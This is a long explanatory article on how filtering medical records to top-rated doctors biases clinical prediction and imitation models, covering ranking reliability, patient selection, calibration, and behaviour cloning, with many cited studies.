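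For primary care, Yu, Mehrotra and Adams (2013) found that reliability was high for counts of visits and tests, averaging above 0.85, and lower for hospital admissions, readmissions and emergency visits. So the measures most informative about a patient's health were among the hardest to attribute to a doctor.

Ranking whole practices instead of individual doctors bases each score on more patients. Mehrotra, Adams and Thomas (2010) found that cost scores were more reliable for groups of physicians, but that a group's score poorly predicted the performance of its individual members. Training on every record from a top-rated clinic would therefore mean learning from many ordinary doctors.

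### When luck enters the training data

An unreliable ranking chooses the wrong doctors. If it is based on patient deaths and the developer trains the model on the same patients, the training data also includes the lucky outcomes that put a doctor at the top.

In the extreme case, all doctors are equally good, and each has 100 patients with a 5% risk of death. By chance, some doctors will have 2 deaths and others 8. The 20% of doctors with the fewest deaths will average about 2.2 per 100 patients, although they are no better than their colleagues. Selecting their records is a mild form of selecting records by outcome, so an outcome model trained on them would learn a risk of about 2.2% for patients whose real risk is 5%.

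Real differences in skill barely change the result. If the doctors' true death rates vary by 1 percentage point, as in the earlier example, the fifth with the lowest recorded rates average about 2.0 deaths per 100, while their true average is about 4.5. They are slightly better than average, but their recorded death rate is less than half their true rate.

The remedy is to rank the doctors on one period and train on another. If the developer picks the best fifth on 2024 data and trains on their 2025 patients, the luck does not carry over, and the new records will show about 4.5 deaths per 100. This leaves only half the data for training. A developer can recover some of the rest by also ranking on 2025 and training on 2024. Either way, no patient's death affects whether that patient's own record is kept.

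Shrinkage makes the ranking itself fairer. It pulls each doctor's rate towards the average, and pulls hardest where the data are thin:

estimated rate = average + reliability × (observed rate − average)

If the average death rate is 5%, shrinkage gives a doctor with 3 deaths among 100 patients an estimate of 4.7%, and one with 30 deaths among 1,000 an estimate of 3.6%. Without shrinkage, both estimates would be 3%. Death rates vary most in small samples, so a ranking without shrinkage tends to have doctors with few patients at both ends. But shrinkage changes only the estimates. If the first doctor was lucky, the records still contain only 3 deaths, so the developer also needs the separate training period.

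This kind of luck affects an imitation model less, because the model is trained on doctors' decisions, and a lucky run of survivors does not change what a doctor prescribed. But the "top" doctors are close to average in skill, so the model learns roughly average care from only a fraction of the records.

### How patients and doctors sort themselves

Repeating the ranking in a second period removes luck but not differences between patients. A surgeon who avoids difficult cases this year will probably avoid them next year too, and will rank high both times. The RAND tutorial warns that a score can be highly reliable because similar patients see the same doctor, even if doctors don't differ in skill.

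Dranove and colleagues studied what happens when doctors know someone is scoring them. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, when Pennsylvania began publishing both. Dranove and colleagues compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994, using records from Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. They used patients' hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year to measure how ill the patients were.

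After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill, relative to the trend elsewhere. Heart-attack patients, who arrive as emergencies and cannot be chosen by surgeons, showed no similar change. This suggests that surgeons picked healthier patients for bypass surgery, and in an earlier survey 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to pick healthier patients.

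Among sicker heart-attack patients, those who had also been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%. The evidence that more of them died was weaker, as the increase was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. A surgeon's published death rate can therefore improve while patients as a whole fare worse, because the rate leaves out patients who never got an operation.

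Weak surgeons may gain the most from choosing their patients. If good and bad surgeons get similar results on healthy patients and differ mainly on sick ones, a bad surgeon who operates only on healthy patients is hard to tell from a good one. That surgeon's records could be selected for training, and they would include few of the sick patients, whose results depend most on skill.

Patients also sort themselves among doctors, often in the opposite direction. After the report cards appeared in New York and Pennsylvania, severely ill heart-attack patients shifted towards teaching hospitals, which would make those hospitals look worse on any score that didn't account for severity. So a developer can't assume that a mortality ranking always overrates or always underrates the best doctors.

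Ye, Westling and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric identification of causal effects in clustered observational studies with differential selection*, show that when patients know a provider's status before choosing, a fair comparison must adjust for each patient's characteristics as well as the provider's. A hospital that publishes its ranking should expect the mix of patients seeing its top doctors to change, so records from before publication are safer to compare.

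Patients' choice of doctor can reverse a comparison of death rates. Lu and Rui (2014), in *Can We Trust Online Physician Ratings?*, matched reviews of Florida heart surgeons to hospital records. Five-star surgeons' patients died more often than other surgeons' patients, but sicker patients were also more likely to choose five-star surgeons. Once Lu and Rui modelled that choice, the five-star surgeons had significantly lower death rates. The published version (Lu and Rui, 2018) focused on bypass patients who had arrived through the emergency department, where there is less time to choose a surgeon. Surgeons rated below four stars again had higher death rates than those with better ratings or none.

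Ratings may track skill better in heart surgery than in most fields, since families can see whether the patient survived. HealthExec's *Online ratings do not correlate to physician performance* describes a study by Timothy Daskivich and colleagues of 78 specialists in eight fields, rated on five websites. Ratings showed no significant correlation with scores based on readmissions, length of stay and cost, and only 5% to 32% of the low performers had low ratings. A study of 78 doctors could miss a weak correlation, but selecting doctors by their ratings requires a strong one.

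Many doctors also have too few reviews to rank. Physician's Weekly reported that only 21% of Florida's cardiac surgeons had received any ratings over nine years, with an average of 1.9 each. Kaiser Permanente's *Online physician ratings may not be accurate* reports that online ratings of the health system's doctors began to resemble its internal ones only after a doctor had at least 15 reviews. A developer who selects only five-star doctors may therefore include some whose rating comes from a single patient.

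### Measuring skill when assignment is close to random

Doctors may still differ in skill. When chance decides which doctor a patient sees, the patients are similar on average from one doctor to the next, even in ways that nobody recorded, so a lasting difference in results must come from something other than the patients.

Doyle and colleagues found such a case in a US veterans' hospital where two medical schools ran separate teams. Patients whose social security number ended in an odd digit went to one school's team, and the rest went to the other's. One school was among the best in the country and the other ranked near the middle. Nearly all of the first school's trainee doctors passed the national internal medicine exam, compared with about 85% of the second's. The teams shared nurses, laboratories and consulting specialists, and their patients had almost identical average ages, 63.0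 and 62.8.

Across nearly 30,000 patients and 13 years, treating the top school's patients cost about 10% less, and up to 25% less for complicated conditions, mostly because the team ordered fewer tests and ordered them sooner. These patients did not live longer. Their one-year mortality was 0.7 percentage points higher than that of the lower-ranked school's patients, a difference small enough to be chance, and the data are consistent with an advantage for the top school of at most about 0.2 points. Doyle and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that surgeons who trained at prestigious programmes were more likely to be named a "best doctor" by colleagues, but that such training had no relation to their patients' mortality.

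An order recommender trained on the top team's records might well learn to recommend fewer tests without lowering survival, which would be a gain, but the results don't suggest that selecting records by reputation would save more lives. The study covers only one hospital, and because it compares whole teams, it can't rule out large differences between doctors on the same team.

Other studies did find differences that matter to patients. Currie and Zhang (2025), in *Doing More with Less*, studied the veterans' health system, which assigns patients to primary care providers nearly at random. They scored providers by how often their patients later needed hospital or emergency care for certain conditions. Patients whose provider scored one standard deviation better on mental health had a 3.8% lower risk of death over the next three years, and their care cost 4.4% less. An earlier version of the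 paper reports a sample of 802,777 veterans and 7,548 providers. Luck alone can't explain the scores, because they predicted later results.

Differences between doctors are even clearer in diagnosis. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied 5.5 million chest X-rays read by radiologists in veterans' emergency departments. Cases reach these radiologists almost at random within each place and time, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*. Radiologists can differ in caution as well as skill. More cautious radiologists miss fewer cases of pneumonia but raise more false alarms, while more skilled ones can do better on both. The team separated caution from skill by comparing how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia with how often each missed it. Skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute.

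A large enough difference in training can also matter. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared nurse practitioners with physicians in 44 veterans' emergency departments, where patients were again assigned almost at random. On average, the nurse practitioners used more resources and their patients did worse.

Most of this evidence comes from American veterans, who are largely older men, and from settings where patients don't pick their doctor. Patients do pick famous specialists, so the rankings that developers most want to use are the hardest to verify this way. But many hospitals assign some patients by chance, for instance when emergency patients see whoever is on duty. A developer can check that these patients look similar across doctors, rank the doctors on them alone, and compare the result with the ranking from all patients. If a doctor ranks high among all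 patients but not among those assigned by chance, the high rank is probably due to how the doctor's other patients were selected.

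## How the filter distorts predictions of what will happen to a patient

Even if the top-rated doctors are better than their colleagues, a model trained on their records to predict outcomes can be wrong about other doctors' patients. The top-rated doctors may see different patients, treat them differently, or order tests for different reasons, and their records may leave out some deaths. Each of these causes a different error, so a developer who knows only that the model fails elsewhere can't tell how to fix it.

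### Different patients with the same risks

In the mildest case, which statisticians call covariate shift, the top doctors' patients differ from the target population in their mix of recorded characteristics, P(X), but patients with the same characteristics face the same risk, P(Y | X), whoever treats them.

How much harm this does depends on overlap, the condition that every kind of target patient appears in the training data. Suppose the risk of dying after an operation doubles with each decade of age: 2% at 40, 4% at 50, 8% at 60, 16% at 70 and 32% at 80. A famous surgeon operates on equal numbers of patients aged 40, 50 and 60. A flexible model that estimates the risk at each age separately will be right for all three groups, even at a hospital with five times as many 60-year-olds. But it has no data on 80-year-olds and can only guess their risk.

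A simpler model also extrapolates, and its predictions can look trustworthy. A straight line fitted to the surgeon's results is off by less than one percentage point at ages 40, 50 and 60. At 80 it predicts a risk of 13.7%, less than half the true figure, and no test on the surgeon's own patients would reveal the error. Adding a handful of older patients helps only a little, because ten 80-year-olds might easily include two deaths or four, giving an estimate of 20% or 40%.

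A change in the mix of patients also changes what an alarm means, even when the model is as good as before at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity, so it raises an alarm for 90% of patients who have a disease, and 90% specificity, so it stays silent for 90% of those who don't. The chance that an alarm is right also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

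P(disease | alarm) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a specialist's clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, the model produces 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 79% of its alarms are correct. At a general practice where 5% have the disease, the same model produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 32% are correct. A family doctor who trusted the alarms as much as the specialist does would send many healthy people for further tests.

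### Better care lowers the recorded risk

Top doctors may also treat the same patients differently. A patient's recorded risk is an average over the treatments that doctors choose. If π(t | x) is the probability that a doctor gives treatment t to a patient with characteristics x, then

risk under π = Σₜ π(t | x) × P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = t)

Suppose early treatment cuts the risk of death from 25% to 10%. Top doctors treat 90% of their patients early, so their patients' average risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 25% = 11.5%. Other doctors treat only half of theirs early, so their patients' average risk is 17.5%. A model trained on the top doctors' records will predict 11.5% for both groups.

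The error does most harm when a hospital uses the prediction to decide who needs help. Suppose the hospital sends a specialist team to every patient with a predicted risk above 15%. Patients of other doctors whose actual risk is 17.5% will get no visit, because the model predicts a risk below the threshold for them. Its prediction is too low because a top doctor would probably have treated them in time.

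The 11.5% is correct only as the patient's risk of dying in a top doctor's care. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes a famous case of mistaking the risk under one kind of care for the risk under another. In 1997, researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would survive with ordinary hospital care. They hoped to use it to decide whom to send home, and stated their assumption that low-risk patients would face similar risks at home and in hospital. The assumption failed for patients with asthma, who survived more often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals tended to admit them straight to intensive care, which they would not get at home.

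A later team noticed the odd result and changed the model's weight for asthma by hand. Lasko and colleagues argue that this missed the real problem, which was that the model was predicting the wrong thing. Their argument also applies to filtered records, where correcting one odd weight doesn't help if every prediction assumes a standard of care that most patients won't receive.

One solution is to predict the risk under a stated treatment. Researchers write this as E[Y(a) | X], the expected outcome if a patient with characteristics X received treatment a. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) mainly targets this quantity. With two options, a developer can train one model for each, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes. In the example, one model would predict 10% and the other 25%, and any hospital that knew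 how often it gave the treatment early could calculate its average risk.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out when such a model can be learned from ordinary records. For the risk without treatment, the formula is

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

In practice, the developer trains only on patients who went untreated. This works if treated and untreated patients with the same X are otherwise alike, and if some patients of every kind went untreated. Filtering by doctor makes both conditions less likely to hold. In the example, the top doctors left only 100 of 1,000 patients without early treatment, while the other doctors left 500. Those 100 are also likely to be unusual, since a doctor who treats nine patients in ten early probably had a reason not to treat the tenth.

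Developers who use AI to write prediction code should be especially careful here. Zhang and Coston gave data and a description of a prediction problem to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked them for code. The goal was to predict outcomes without an intervention, but past decisions had affected the outcomes in the data. In the healthcare task, when the request included no hint, none of the six models tested in August 2026 accounted for this, and the five newer models did so in only 2% of their responses. In another 40%, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but didn't solve it in the code. When the request specified the target, the assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of responses were right.

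A gap between predicted and actual deaths can have causes other than treatment. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) examines when comparing the two kinds of outcome can measure a treatment's effect. In its case study, researchers predict how many patients given proton therapy would have had trouble swallowing after standard photon therapy, and compare this with how many did after proton therapy. The difference is the effect of proton therapy only if the prediction is right for those patients. Similarly, if the model predicts that 11.5% of other doctors' patients will die and 17.5% do, the cause may be later treatment, sicker patients or both.

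### When deaths are missing from the records

The filter can also remove records because of how they ended. Suppose p is the true risk of death and the developer keeps records of deaths r times as often as records of survivors. Then

recorded risk = r × p / (r × p + 1 − p)

If the developer keeps deaths half as often as survivors (r = 0.5), a true risk of 20% looks like 11%.

A developer who ranks doctors by mortality and trains on the same patients accidentally selects records with too few deaths, because the ranking favours doctors who had fewer deaths by chance. Even if the ranking is fair, a surgeon's records will also contain too few deaths if dying patients move to a palliative care team and the hospital files their deaths under that team.

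For some models the damage is simple. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, adds up a patient's characteristics to get the logarithm of the odds:

log odds = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Odds compare deaths with survivors, so a 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4. If the filter removes half the deaths, those odds become 1 to 8, and the odds for every other patient are halved too. This lowers the model's intercept, α, by about 0.69 and leaves every slope, β, unchanged. The model still learns correctly how much each characteristic raises the odds, but it underestimates every patient's risk. Recalibration can correct this if the developer knows the true death rate, which can't be calculated from the filtered records alone.

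The slopes change too if the missing deaths are concentrated in one group. Suppose the true risk is 20% for older patients and 10% for younger ones, and the palliative team takes half of the older patients who die but none of the younger. The risks in the surgeon's records will be 11% and 10%. A model trained on those records would give age little weight, and raising all its predictions by the same amount would not restore the difference between the groups.

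Chauhan and colleagues built an extreme version of this into their synthetic data. A misleading pattern predicted the outcome almost perfectly among the patients they kept but was almost always wrong among those they left out. AUROC was on average more than 7% lower on the whole target population than on patients like those selected, and up to 22% lower in the worst setting. Hospital records are unlikely to contain such a sharp reversal, so these figures are a poor guide to the typical drop in AUROC.

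### When a test order carries a doctor's suspicion

A record can mean different things depending on who made it. Doctors often order a test because they suspect something, so the order itself is evidence of illness before any result comes back. How strong that evidence is depends on how readily the doctor orders tests:

P(Y = 1 | order) = P(order | Y = 1) × P(Y = 1) / P(order)

Suppose 10% of patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. A careful specialist orders a troponin test for 90% of the patients having a heart attack and 10% of the others, so half of the patients tested are having one. Another emergency department tests 95% of the patients having a heart attack and 60% of the others, so only 15% of the patients tested there are having one. If a model learned from the specialist's records that a troponin order means a 50% risk of heart attack, it would badly overestimate the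 risk for patients tested in the other department.

Top doctors may well order tests differently. At the veterans' hospital that Doyle and colleagues studied, the team from the more prestigious medical school ordered fewer tests, so each test it ordered may have reflected more concern about the patient.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan et al., 2021) tested how much a model can predict from doctors' actions alone. It calls a record "clinician-initiated" if it results from a clinician's decision, such as ordering an unusual test, rather than from a routine order or a measurement of the patient's body. In one of its examples, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count lived longer, on average, than patients with a normal count taken at an unusual time. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient,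 so the timing of the test can be more informative than its result.

The team used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The records list what the hospital did on the first day, such as tests, drugs and scans, but not the test results. For comparison, the team used a published model that drew on full medical records, including test results and doctors' notes.

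| Outcome | AUROC from billing records | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", repeating what the doctor already suspects. But the gap for deaths isn't trivial. A model with an AUROC of 0.89 ranks a patient who died and one who survived in the wrong order about 11% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model with 0.95. The full-records model also used data from only two hospitals and had a complete first day of data, which the billing model often lacked. Some charges reflect the patient's condition more than the doctor's judgement, since almost any doctor would put a patient who can't breathe on a ventilator.

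Later studies compared the two kinds of information in the same patients. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, a model that used only how often staff took each measurement, and how often it was missing, predicted death within 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.76. A model that used only the measured values reached 0.85, and one that used both reached 0.86. A 2026 comparison covering 305,732 admissions to a Boston hospital found a smaller difference. Test-ordering patterns predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.932 for laboratory values and vital signs and 0.934 for all of these together.

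Ordering patterns contain a lot of information, but most of it is also in the test results. In these two datasets, a developer could leave out the ordering patterns and lose almost no accuracy. That would remove one of the things most likely to differ between top doctors and others, but some of the doctor's influence would remain, because a result exists only if someone ordered the test.

Some developers use order counts on purpose. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) counted how often patients had each laboratory test in their first 24 hours in intensive care, because sicker patients tend to be treated more intensively. This is reasonable if the model will be used in the hospitals that supplied the data. It is riskier if the counts come from a few selected doctors, because the model would treat those doctors' ordering habits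 as a measure of severity.

Such a model can also mislead the doctor who uses it. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects a dangerous illness, orders a test and rules the illness out when the result is normal. A model that relies on the test having been ordered would still predict a high risk, and the doctor might start looking for a problem that isn't there.

None of these studies compared top-rated doctors with others. The closest evidence is that the billing model trained on all admissions did worse on heart-attack patients than one trained only on those patients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that the same action may mean different things in different settings. Its meaning could plausibly also vary between doctors, but that is an inference.

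### Why AUROC can stay high while calibration fails

If the filter removes half of all deaths, regardless of patients' characteristics, the model predicts a lower risk for every patient but still ranks patients in the same order, so calibration fails while AUROC stays the same.

A change in the mix of patients affects AUROC and calibration differently (van Amsterdam, 2024, *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*). AUROC depends on the characteristics of patients with and without the outcome, P(X | Y). Calibration depends on how likely the outcome is for patients with given characteristics, P(Y | X). Which measure stays the same depends on whether the model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects.

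Diagnosis usually means inferring a cause, the disease, from its effects, the symptoms. A hospital may have more heart attacks among its chest-pain patients than a general practice does, but a heart attack tends to produce the same symptoms in both. A model trained in one setting and used in the other therefore keeps about the same AUROC but is no longer well calibrated. In a simulation by van Amsterdam, 20% of patients in a screening programme and 50% in a hospital have a disease, and a single symptom score averages one standard deviation higher in patients with the disease than in those without it. AUROC is about 0.76 in both places. But a patient whose score is halfway between the averages for those two groups has a 20% chance of disease in the screening programme and a 50% chance in the hospital. A model trained on the screening patients would predict 20% in both places.

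Prognosis usually means predicting a later effect, such as death, from causes such as age and blood pressure. If patients with the same characteristics face the same risk everywhere, a model that is well calibrated on the selected doctors' patients stays well calibrated on other patients, but its AUROC can change. For example, if a surgeon accepts only patients whose risk of death is between 30% and 40%, it is hard to predict which of them will die because their risks are so similar. The model's AUROC may be low for these patients and higher for ordinary patients, even though every predicted risk is correct in both groups.

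Van Amsterdam tested the theory on real heart-disease models, using a published review, and found that AUROC varied more between studies for prognosis than for diagnosis, as the theory predicts. However, only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies were of diagnostic models, so this is weak support.

The reassuring result for prognosis does not hold if the place of treatment also affects the outcome directly, as it does when top doctors treat patients better. An outcome model trained on their records can therefore be miscalibrated for patients treated elsewhere, even if its developers recorded every relevant patient characteristic.

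| How the top doctors' records differ | AUROC on other doctors' patients | Predicted risks for those patients |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of patients, with overlap and the same risks | May rise or fall | Still correct |
| More effective treatment | Often similar, but lower if treatment changes which patients are at most risk, as with asthma | Too low |
| Deaths missing at the same rate for all patients | Unchanged | Too low |
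| Different reasons for ordering tests | Probably lower | Too high or too low |

### Telling selection from overfitting

Clinical models failed at new hospitals long before anyone filtered records by doctor. Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it failed on outside data. Lasko and colleagues divide the causes of such failures into two groups. Developers can control the first, which includes overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training records. The second comes from how medicine produces its data, and includes differences in how common the causes of disease are and in how each hospital decides what to measure and record.

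Overfitting and selection both make a model look better in development than in use, but a developer can tell them apart by testing on two sets of new patients. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.95 on its training records, 0.75 on new patients of the same top doctors and 0.74 on other doctors' patients. Most of the drop occurs with new patients of the same doctors, which points to overfitting. If the three figures are 0.86, 0.85 and 0.74, the model has learned something that holds for the top doctors' patients but not for other doctors' patients. The developer should compare calibration in the same way, since deaths missing from the training records may not affect AUROC.

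The filter can cause overfitting as well as selection bias, because a model trained on fewer records overfits more easily. More records from the same doctors would reduce the overfitting but not the selection bias.

Data leakage can also look like selection bias. It occurs when the training data contain information the model won't have when it is used, or when the test data share patients with the training data. CheXNet, a well-known model for reading chest X-rays, at first used data divided by image instead of by patient, so the same person could appear in both training and testing. The model still failed at other hospitals after this was corrected. A top doctor's long-standing patients could cause the same leak, because each may have dozens of visits on file.

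A model can also appear to make errors because a diagnosis is defined differently in the records used to test it. A sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, did worse in an outside test partly because the testers defined sepsis more carefully. If top-rated doctors record a diagnosis only after a confirming test and others record it on suspicion, a model trained on the top-rated doctors' records will seem to fail on the others' patients even when it correctly identifies who is ill.

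Lasko and colleagues argue that differences between hospitals probably cause many of the failures, but they know of no experiment that has measured how many. They also warn that a powerful model can learn which physician ordered a test and what that means for the patient. A model trained on filtered records would learn the habits of the few doctors whose records the developer kept.

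## How the filter distorts recommendations copied from doctors' decisions

An outcome model trained on top doctors' records can misjudge other patients' risks. An imitation model can also give bad advice even when it copies the doctors' decisions accurately, because a decision that was right when a top doctor made it may be wrong for a doctor who lacks that doctor's knowledge or equipment, or who treats different patients.

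### How an imitation model learns

The standard method is behaviour cloning, which turns copying a doctor into an ordinary prediction problem. Training repeats four steps for each recorded decision:

1. The program takes the patient's state, meaning what the record contained just before the decision, as a list of numbers.
2. The model gives each possible decision a probability.
3. The program looks up what the doctor did and calculates the loss, −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that decision.
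4. The program adjusts the model slightly so that p rises.

The loss is 1.61 if the model gave a probability of 20% to the antibiotic that the doctor prescribed, and 0.51 if it gave 60%. Over many patients with similar records, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often doctors made each choice. If 70 of 100 such patients got the antibiotic, the model learns to give it a probability of 70%. The loss does not depend on whether the patients recovered. The method also does not require good decisions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the expert as any decision-maker, not necessarily the best possible one.

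The oncologists who trained Watson for Oncology did something similar. According to Scientific American's *Can a Supercomputer Suggest the Best Cancer Treatment?*, they gave it descriptions of patients and then the correct treatment for each. Mark Kris, the lung cancer specialist who led the work, compared this to showing a young doctor how specialists would treat a certain patient, though a young doctor, unlike Watson, can ask why they chose that treatment.

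### A model of ordinary primary care

In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate ordinary clinicians' decisions, then tested a version adjusted to those of the most respected clinicians. They used 707,598 visits by 63,176 patients aged 65 or over at Penn Medicine, an American academic health system, between mid-2015 and mid-2023. They trained the model on the first six years and tested it on 104,799 visits from the last year.

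For each visit, the model received 2,738 numbers describing the patient's previous year (diagnoses, drugs, test results and notes) and the symptoms noted that day. It predicted which of 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders, such as blood tests and scans, the clinician would record. The average AUROC for diagnoses was 0.896 when every diagnosis counted equally and 0.995 when common diagnoses counted more. For orders, the figures were 0.786 and 0.812.

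Much of the success in predicting diagnoses came from repeating old ones. When the team removed patients' earlier diagnoses from the input, the equally weighted AUROC fell from 0.896 to 0.651. It is easy to predict that a patient who had diabetes last year will have it on this year's list, but that prediction doesn't help a doctor find a disease that everyone has missed.

Ten primary care clinicians then reviewed lists of diagnoses and orders for 799 of the test visits, without knowing whether each list came from a model or from the real clinician. They marked every item they disagreed with and anything missing. The team had decided in advance to call two sources equivalent if they differed by less than one disagreement per visit. On diagnoses, the model and the real clinicians differed by 0.31, well within the margin. On orders, reviewers had about 1.3 more disagreements per visit with the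 model, which typically listed six orders where the real clinicians had made four.

The reviewers judged whether the lists were reasonable, not whether the diagnoses were correct. Clinicians often overlook depression and delirium in older patients, so a model that copies clinicians may leave these conditions off its lists, and a reviewer who also tends to overlook them may not notice.

To find the most respected diagnosticians, the team asked 437 clinicians to name skilled colleagues. Only 93 replied, and an analysis of who had named whom picked out 25. The team then trained the model further on those 25 clinicians' visits and tested it on everyone's patients:

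| Equally weighted AUROC | Trained on all clinicians | Trained further on 25 peer-recommended clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.896 | 0.823 |
| Orders | 0.786 | 0.662 |

The second model was also less well calibrated, though it was more precise on very rare diagnoses and orders. These scores measure agreement with ordinary clinicians, so a model that had learned to recommend better care than theirs would also score lower. The blinded reviewers could have given credit for better care, but they found no significant difference between the two models.

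The 25 clinicians' visits in the test year also included fewer of the diagnoses, 522 compared with 649 for all clinicians, partly because there were far fewer visits. Streiffer and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the effects of the clinicians' expertise from selection bias, since other clinicians may send these 25 more complex patients.

### Reasons missing from the record

A doctor may notice that a patient is too breathless to finish a sentence, or hear from her that she has stopped taking her tablets. If nobody writes this down, the record contains the decision without the reason for it.

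Suppose two drugs treat the same condition. Drug A works for 70% of patients and drug B for the other 30%. A sign visible only on examination shows which drug a patient needs, but the two groups' records look identical. An ordinary doctor who doesn't know the sign gives everyone drug A and is right 70% of the time. A top doctor checks for the sign and is always right.

In the top doctor's records, 70% of these identical-looking patients got A and 30% got B. If a model trained on those records always recommends the more common drug, it is right 70% of the time, no better than the ordinary doctor. If it recommends each drug as often as the top doctor did, it is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The model can't match the top doctor because the doctor's whole advantage came from the examination, which the model can't perform.

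*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a similar example from driving. Drones filming cars from above record their speed and position but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simple version of the problem, the drivers always act correctly and score 1, while a perfect copy of their recorded behaviour scores 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that copying is safe if the model has all the information that the expert used and no hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome. Copying can also be safe when information is missing, provided that the missing information affected the patient only through the decision. For example, if a doctor chose between two equally good drugs because one was already on the shelf, leaving that fact out of the data does not make the model's recommendations worse.

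Records can also include choices the doctor never intended. If a pharmacy runs short of a drug and substitutes another for months, a model may learn the substitution as the doctor's preference. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that when such hidden disturbances can persist over time, it is impossible to separate them from the expert's intentions using the data alone.

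Doctors seem to use information that a model may lack. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, whom doctors had either admitted to hospital or sent home. They formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs to a standard risk score, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, and checked how swapping the decisions within each pair would affect accuracy. If the doctors used nothing beyond the nine inputs, swapping should make the decisions less accurate about as often as it makes them more accurate. Swapping would have made the decisions less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in 2.

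The doctors were still less accurate overall than a simple rule. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right for 60% of patients and caught 98% of those who needed hospital care, while the doctors were right for 55% and caught 99%. So decisions can contain valuable information even when they aren't very accurate. A full medical record also contains far more than the nine inputs, and might explain some of what the doctors knew. For example, blood thinners make bleeding more dangerous but are not part of the score, and a patient's record may or may not list them.

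None of this evidence shows that top doctors rely on unrecorded information more than others do. It is plausible, since examination and judgement are part of what makes a doctor good. If they do, their decisions are the hardest to copy from records.

### Advice that depends on the setting

A heart specialist may send home a patient with mild chest pain because the clinic can scan him the next morning. A model trained on that specialist's decisions would learn that such patients can go home. In a town where patients wait three weeks for a scan, the same advice could leave a serious heart problem untreated.

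Some recommendations copied from doctors' decisions can't be followed elsewhere. According to IBM, Watson for Oncology agreed with doctors at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea, on 73% of high-risk colon cancers but on only 49% of certain stomach cancers. According to Fierce Biotech, the investigators' explanation was that doctors in the United States, where Watson was trained, use some drugs that doctors in South Korea do not, and vice versa. Andrew Norden of IBM concluded that the tool needs adjusting for each country. Watson reportedly learned from hypothetical cases, but real American records would also have reflected the drugs that American doctors use.

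How often a system agrees with local doctors doesn't show which of them is right. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, note that doctors' agreement with Watson was quite low at some hospitals, while studies supported by IBM claimed rates of up to 96%. Low agreement could mean that the system gives bad advice or that the hospital's treatments are out of date. In both cases, though, the advice is of little use if the recommended drug isn't available.

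Doctors' habits can differ even within one health system. In the Penn Medicine data, the 25 peer-recommended clinicians ordered a basic metabolic panel, a small set of routine blood tests, at 21% of visits, compared with 10% for all clinicians. They ordered the larger comprehensive panel at 19% of visits, compared with 31% for all clinicians.

The model trained further on their visits reproduced the habit. In visits where it predicted at least a 25% chance of a basic panel, the 25 clinicians had ordered one 36% of the time, compared with 18% for all clinicians. This difference may be harmless, since the two panels overlap and either may be appropriate. But a developer who saw only the records could easily mistake a local habit for better judgement.

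### Few examples of recovering from mistakes

When a model guides a whole course of treatment, each recommendation affects the patient's condition at the next decision. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that small copying errors can then compound.

Suppose a model recommends treatment every hour and makes an error 1% of the time when the patient is in a condition that the expert's patients also reach. If errors had no lasting effect, we would expect 0.24 errors in 24 hours. But one error may put the patient in a condition absent from the training records, so the model has no expert decision to copy. If every later decision is then wrong too, the expected number of errors rises to 2.8 in 24 hours and 10.1 in 48, so doubling the length of treatment more than triples the errors.

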